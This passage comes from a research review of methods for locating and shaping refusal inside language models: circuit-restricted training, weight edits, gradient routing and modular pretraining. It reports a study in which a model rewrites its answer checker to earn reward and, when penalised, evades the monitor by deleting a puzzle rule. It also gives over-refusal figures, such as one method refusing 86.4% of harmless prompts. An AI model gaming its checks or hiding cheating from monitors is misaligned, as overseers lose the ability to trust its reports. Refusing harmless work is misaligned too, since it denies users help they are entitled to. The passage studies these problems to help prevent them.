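$A$ and $B$ are thin matrices whose product replaces a full matrix of changes, as in the common technique LoRA. The mask $M$ has a 1 for each row in the circuit and a 0 for every other row. Suppose a matrix has three rows and only the first is in the circuit. If $BA$ would add 2, 5 and −1 to the three outputs, the mask changes these to 2, 0 and 0.

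The loss still depends only on the model's outputs. The location of the changes comes from $M$, which the researchers obtained by searching inside the model. Restricted training is therefore an exception to the claim that training leaves this location open, but the loss itself still leaves it open.

The table compares this method with unrestricted LoRA and with training the same number of randomly chosen rows. It shows the percentage of unsafe replies to harmful requests from HarmBench and the percentage of refusals on harmless prompts from XSTest. Before training, the unsafe rates were 50.3% for Llama-3-8B, 34.0% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 39.6% for Mistral-7B.

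| Model and training | Unsafe: unrestricted | Unsafe: random rows | Unsafe: circuit | Over-refusal: unrestricted | Over-refusal: random rows | Over-refusal: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 17.0 | 18.9 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama, DPO | 17.0 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen, supervised | 0.6 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 28.4 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, DPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.8 | 8.0 | 17.6 |
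| Mistral, supervised | 0.6 | 9.4 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Mistral, DPO | 16.4 | 37.7 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

Circuit training produced fewer unsafe replies than unrestricted training in three of the six cases and less over-refusal in four. Its largest loss on three benchmarks of general ability was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for unrestricted training.

The low over-refusal may come partly from refusing too narrowly. XSTest also contains harmful requests that resemble its harmless ones. After supervised circuit training, Llama still gave unsafe replies to 62.0% of these harmful requests, compared with 64.5% before training and 50.5% after unrestricted training.

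The random rows matter most for the question of location, because training rows with no known connection to refusal can evidently produce much of it. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four training seeds per model. In Llama, the average unsafe rate was 5.5% after training the circuit and 20.3% after training random rows. The rates were 11.3% and 19.8% in Qwen, and 5.4% and 12.6% in Mistral. Training the circuit clearly worked better, but training random rows achieved between 63% and 79% of the same reduction from the rates before training.

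### A circuit-restricted edit

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, use a similar restriction to make a model refuse one category of request. They fine-tune two copies of the model inside a circuit, one towards refusing and the other towards complying, and add a multiple of the difference to the original weights:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})$$

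The edit changes less than 5% of the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised refusals of crime-related requests from 42.2% to 83.6%, and refusals of harmless prompts from 1.2% to 2.6%. Editing the same type of matrix without the circuit mask raised refusals of crime-related requests to 86.0% and of harmless prompts to 15.4%, so the mask made the edit much more selective in this case.

As a check, they also edited the components that their method ranked lowest. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each of two of the six models refused.

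| Category | Llama-3.1-8B: unedited | Lowest-ranked | Highest-ranked | Gemma-3-4B: unedited | Lowest-ranked | Highest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2 | 65.0 | 83.6 | 34.8 | 79.8 | 90.8 |
| Hate | 61.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 64.6 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Health | 12.2 | 19.0 | 51.4 | 4.6 | 62.6 | 52.2 |
| Legal | 4.4 | 18.8 | 42.6 | 1.0 | 27.2 | 36.8 |
| Sexual | 8.4 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 8.0 | 70.6 | 74.2 |

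Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that their ranking identifies causally relevant components. The Llama results support this, since the highest-ranked components had an average advantage of about 20 points over the lowest-ranked ones. In Gemma the average advantage was under 4 points. For health, editing Gemma's lowest-ranked components produced more refusals than editing the highest-ranked ones, but it also caused the model to refuse 26.4% of harmless prompts, against 9.6%. The comparison may understate the effect of editing the lowest-ranked components, because it reused the edit strength $\alpha$ that suited the highest-ranked ones.

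The method Kasliwal and colleagues used to find the circuit also limits what the circuit can represent. They compared two runs on the same harmful prompt, one followed by the opening of a refusal and the other by the opening of a compliant answer. A component that recognises the harm in the prompt behaves the same in both runs until the openings differ, so the circuit may describe how the model continues a refusal better than how it decides to refuse. They acknowledge that redundant pathways may remain and that they used only one random seed. Seth and colleagues add that reporting a single circuit hides how much it would vary if the search were repeated.

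### Assigning behaviours to parts during training

Gradient routing doesn't need to find a circuit first. Developers reserve a part of the network and decide which training examples may change it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by replacing an activation $a$ with

$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

The function "stop" passes on the value of $a$ but blocks the gradient, so $a'$ always equals $a$ and the network's output stays the same. During the backward pass, the example can change the weights that produced $a$ when $m = 1$ but not when $m = 0$.

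In one experiment, researchers trained a language model from scratch and routed every occurrence of the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. Adding to that coordinate later made the model write about California. The coordinate also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers hadn't routed. They call this absorption. Once part of a model has features useful for a topic, training on related examples tends to use and strengthen those features instead of building new ones elsewhere.

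Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, mask the gradients of the weights directly, because masking activations still lets some target data change weights outside the reserved part. They treat three kinds of training data differently:

- Examples labelled as the target topic run through the whole network but update only the reserved part.
- Examples labelled as other topics run with the reserved part switched off and update the rest.
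- Unlabelled examples run through the whole network and update all of it.

After training, they delete the reserved part and check what remains. They tested this on biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After the deletion, recovering the original performance on biology took 92 million tokens of further training on the topic, compared with 13 million after a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. A model that had never seen the articles classed as biology needed 85 million. This suggests that little knowledge of biology was left in the other weights. The method reduced training efficiency by about 6%, and some information from unlabelled examples still leaked into the other weights, although less in larger models.

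Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters, with removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. But these modules isolate knowledge rather than refusal. Removing the virology module makes the model answer virology questions badly. Roland and colleagues point out that refusal training leaves the underlying capability in place, so a model that refuses those questions may still be able to answer them.

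The closest case to refusal is cheating, which Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle in which the model also writes the code that checks its answer, so it can earn the reward by changing the check. They added two small modules, "retain" and "forget", to every MLP block. When a monitor flagged a reply as cheating, the reply updated only the forget module. Other replies updated both. In separate training on honest coding problems, they used only the retain module.

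With both modules active, the model cheated by replacing the check in up to 38% of attempts. Without the forget module, it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When the researchers trained the same two modules without routing, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after they removed the forget module. Routing was therefore needed to put the cheating in the forget module.

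None of these studies routed refusal, but developers could adapt the method. They could let examples of refusal update only a reserved module and train the rest of the model on ordinary replies. If removing the module lowered refusals to the base model's rate and restoring it brought them back, the module would be necessary and sufficient for the refusals that training added. The failures that Ward and colleagues report could occur here too. Unlabelled examples of refusal could teach other parts of the model to refuse, or the module could absorb useful abilities that the model would lose when it was removed.

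### From changed weights to the location of refusal

If training changes only some of a model's weights and freezes the rest, the changed weights cause every difference between the original and the trained model. Resetting them restores the original model exactly, including its refusal rate. But this would be true of any set of trained weights, even one chosen at random, so a successful reset is not evidence that refusal belonged in those weights. Removing a routed module is a more informative test because the rest of the model was also learning and could have learned to refuse.

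Refusal may still depend mostly on components that training did not change. If developers let training change only C in the example with A, B and C, then A and B are still the only components that recognise harm.

In Safety Circuit Alignment, the trained rows must depend partly on unchanged components, because at the end of a prompt they receive information about earlier words only through attention, and every attention weight is frozen. Researchers don't yet know whether the frozen heads deliver a finished judgement of harm or just the words from which the trained rows compute it. They could test this by patching each head's output from a matched harmless request into the trained model. They could also train a probe on what the heads deliver to the circuit, using pairs of requests with similar wording. If the probe failed there but succeeded on the circuit's output, and patching that output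 changed refusals, the circuit would probably be the part that recognises harm.

A good benchmark score doesn't show that developers chose the right location either. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at one component doesn't show that the component is necessary or the best place to edit. Training the random rows produced much of the same behaviour, and Wang and Veitch found the same for truthfulness when they optimised edits at random attention heads.

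Random components do worse than selected ones when an experimenter cannot optimise the edit. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) set selected rows of the weight matrices to zero, without further training. They ranked the rows with two methods that estimate how much each row contributes to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Zeroing the rows selected with either method made models refuse requests involving hate and crime, but zeroing random rows in the same layers did not. The two methods gave largely different rows, so Eswar and colleagues claim only that each set is sufficient, not that it is necessary or unique.

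To test whether the choice of location matters, researchers could run Safety Circuit Alignment on several independently extracted circuits, which overlap by only 26% on average, and on random sets of rows of the same size. They could then patch the unchanged components in each trained model. If the same heads and later layers mattered every time, most of the mechanism would lie outside the rows that training changed. If different heads and layers mattered, training would have built a different mechanism in each place.

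Later training could also move refusal. When Yu and colleagues tracked the circuit through ordinary safety fine-tuning, its overlap with the base model's circuit fell to about 60%. If developers confine safety training to a circuit and then train all the weights on something else, they can no longer assume that refusal depends on the same rows. They could check by resetting the circuit's rows to their values from before safety training. If the model still refused as often, other weights would now be producing the refusals. If refusals disappeared, the rows would still be necessary, although other parts of the model might have become necessary too.

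### Concentrated or spread-out refusal

Even if developers could choose where refusal goes, they would have to decide how concentrated to make it. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is above 2. A single component could add 6 to the score on harmful requests, or six components could add 1 each.

An experimenter can find the single component with one ablation, and a developer who wants to correct over-refusal knows where to look. But damage to that component ends refusal. The second version still refuses after losing any three of its components, which also makes it harder to check. Removing one component at a time never changes whether the model refuses, so the experimenter has to remove four together, and there are 15 ways to choose them.

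Seet and colleagues argue for localised systems because people can inspect and intervene in them more easily. They compare this with deep brain stimulation, in which doctors change a patient's behaviour by targeting one region of the brain. One obstacle they describe is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron usually helps to represent several unrelated features. A small refusal circuit could therefore still be hard to interpret, and correcting it could affect other abilities.

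Training only selected neurons does not guarantee that a model will refuse only harmful prompts, either. Yu and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, an earlier method that trains only neurons selected for their response to harmful prompts. After this training, Llama-3-8B gave no unsafe replies on HarmBench, but it refused 86.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, and its score on school mathematics fell from 50.3% to 31.5%.

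Other researchers deliberately spread refusal out. The method in *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) switches off the neurons that refusal depends on most and trains the rest of the network to refuse without them. It also switches off other neurons at random during training, so that refusal doesn't become concentrated in a new small group. *NeuronGuard* (2026) repeatedly identifies the neurons that have taken over, switches them off and continues training, which spreads the safety signal through more of the network.

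Both designs assume that training can move refusal, so a location found at one stage may be out of date at the next. Spreading refusal makes sense if the main worry is losing it by accident, for example when a customer fine-tunes the model on harmless data. Concentrating it makes more sense if developers expect to inspect and correct it often and can protect the finished weights. A developer might combine the two by training a readable module for refusal and spreading a backup through the rest of the network, but the backup would make it harder to tell what the module contributes.

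### Whether behavioural evidence is enough

Some would say that none of this matters as long as the model refuses when it should, because users see only outputs, and a test of outputs covers the whole system, whichever components produced them. Seet and colleagues make the most careful case for this position, although they regard full mechanistic understanding as the ideal. They distinguish interpretability from controllability, the ability to change a model's behaviour reliably without necessarily knowing how the model produces it. Controllability is easier to achieve and can already make a model safer. Eswar and colleagues similarly hold that the components used in a safety edit must be sufficient and specific, and that they need to be shown necessary only if someone claims to have found the mechanism.

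Past results from studying model internals also support this side. Tracing where a model stored a fact barely helped predict where an edit would work, and probes have flagged harmless text as harmful because of familiar phrasing. A developer with limited time might learn more from testing another thousand varied prompts than from analyzing another circuit.

Cloud and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that methods that treat the model as a black box may not be enough when the stakes are high, because internal mechanisms determine how a model behaves outside its training data. In an example from Ward and colleagues, the monitor could detect only one kind of cheating, in which the model replaced the check with one that always passes. When they penalised every flagged reply, the model stopped cheating in this way but learned to delete one of the puzzle's rules from the check, which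 it did on about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model was honest.

The example only partly undermines behavioural testing, because the researchers discovered the hidden cheating with a broader behavioural test, a separate check of the model's answers. The monitor was too narrow to catch it. But developers may not know which test they are missing. The model had also learned to evade the test used to train it, so a refusal rate is weaker evidence when it comes from the same judge or the same kinds of prompt as the training.

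Whether behavioural evidence is enough also depends on whether the model will change. Outputs cannot show whether a refusal score comes from one attention head or two, but the difference doesn't matter if the model stays the same after release. If later compression or fine-tuning disables one head, a model with only one such head may stop refusing while a model with two continues. Rerunning the behavioural tests after every change would catch a loss of refusal on the prompts they cover, but predicting the loss would require knowing which heads the refusal depends on.
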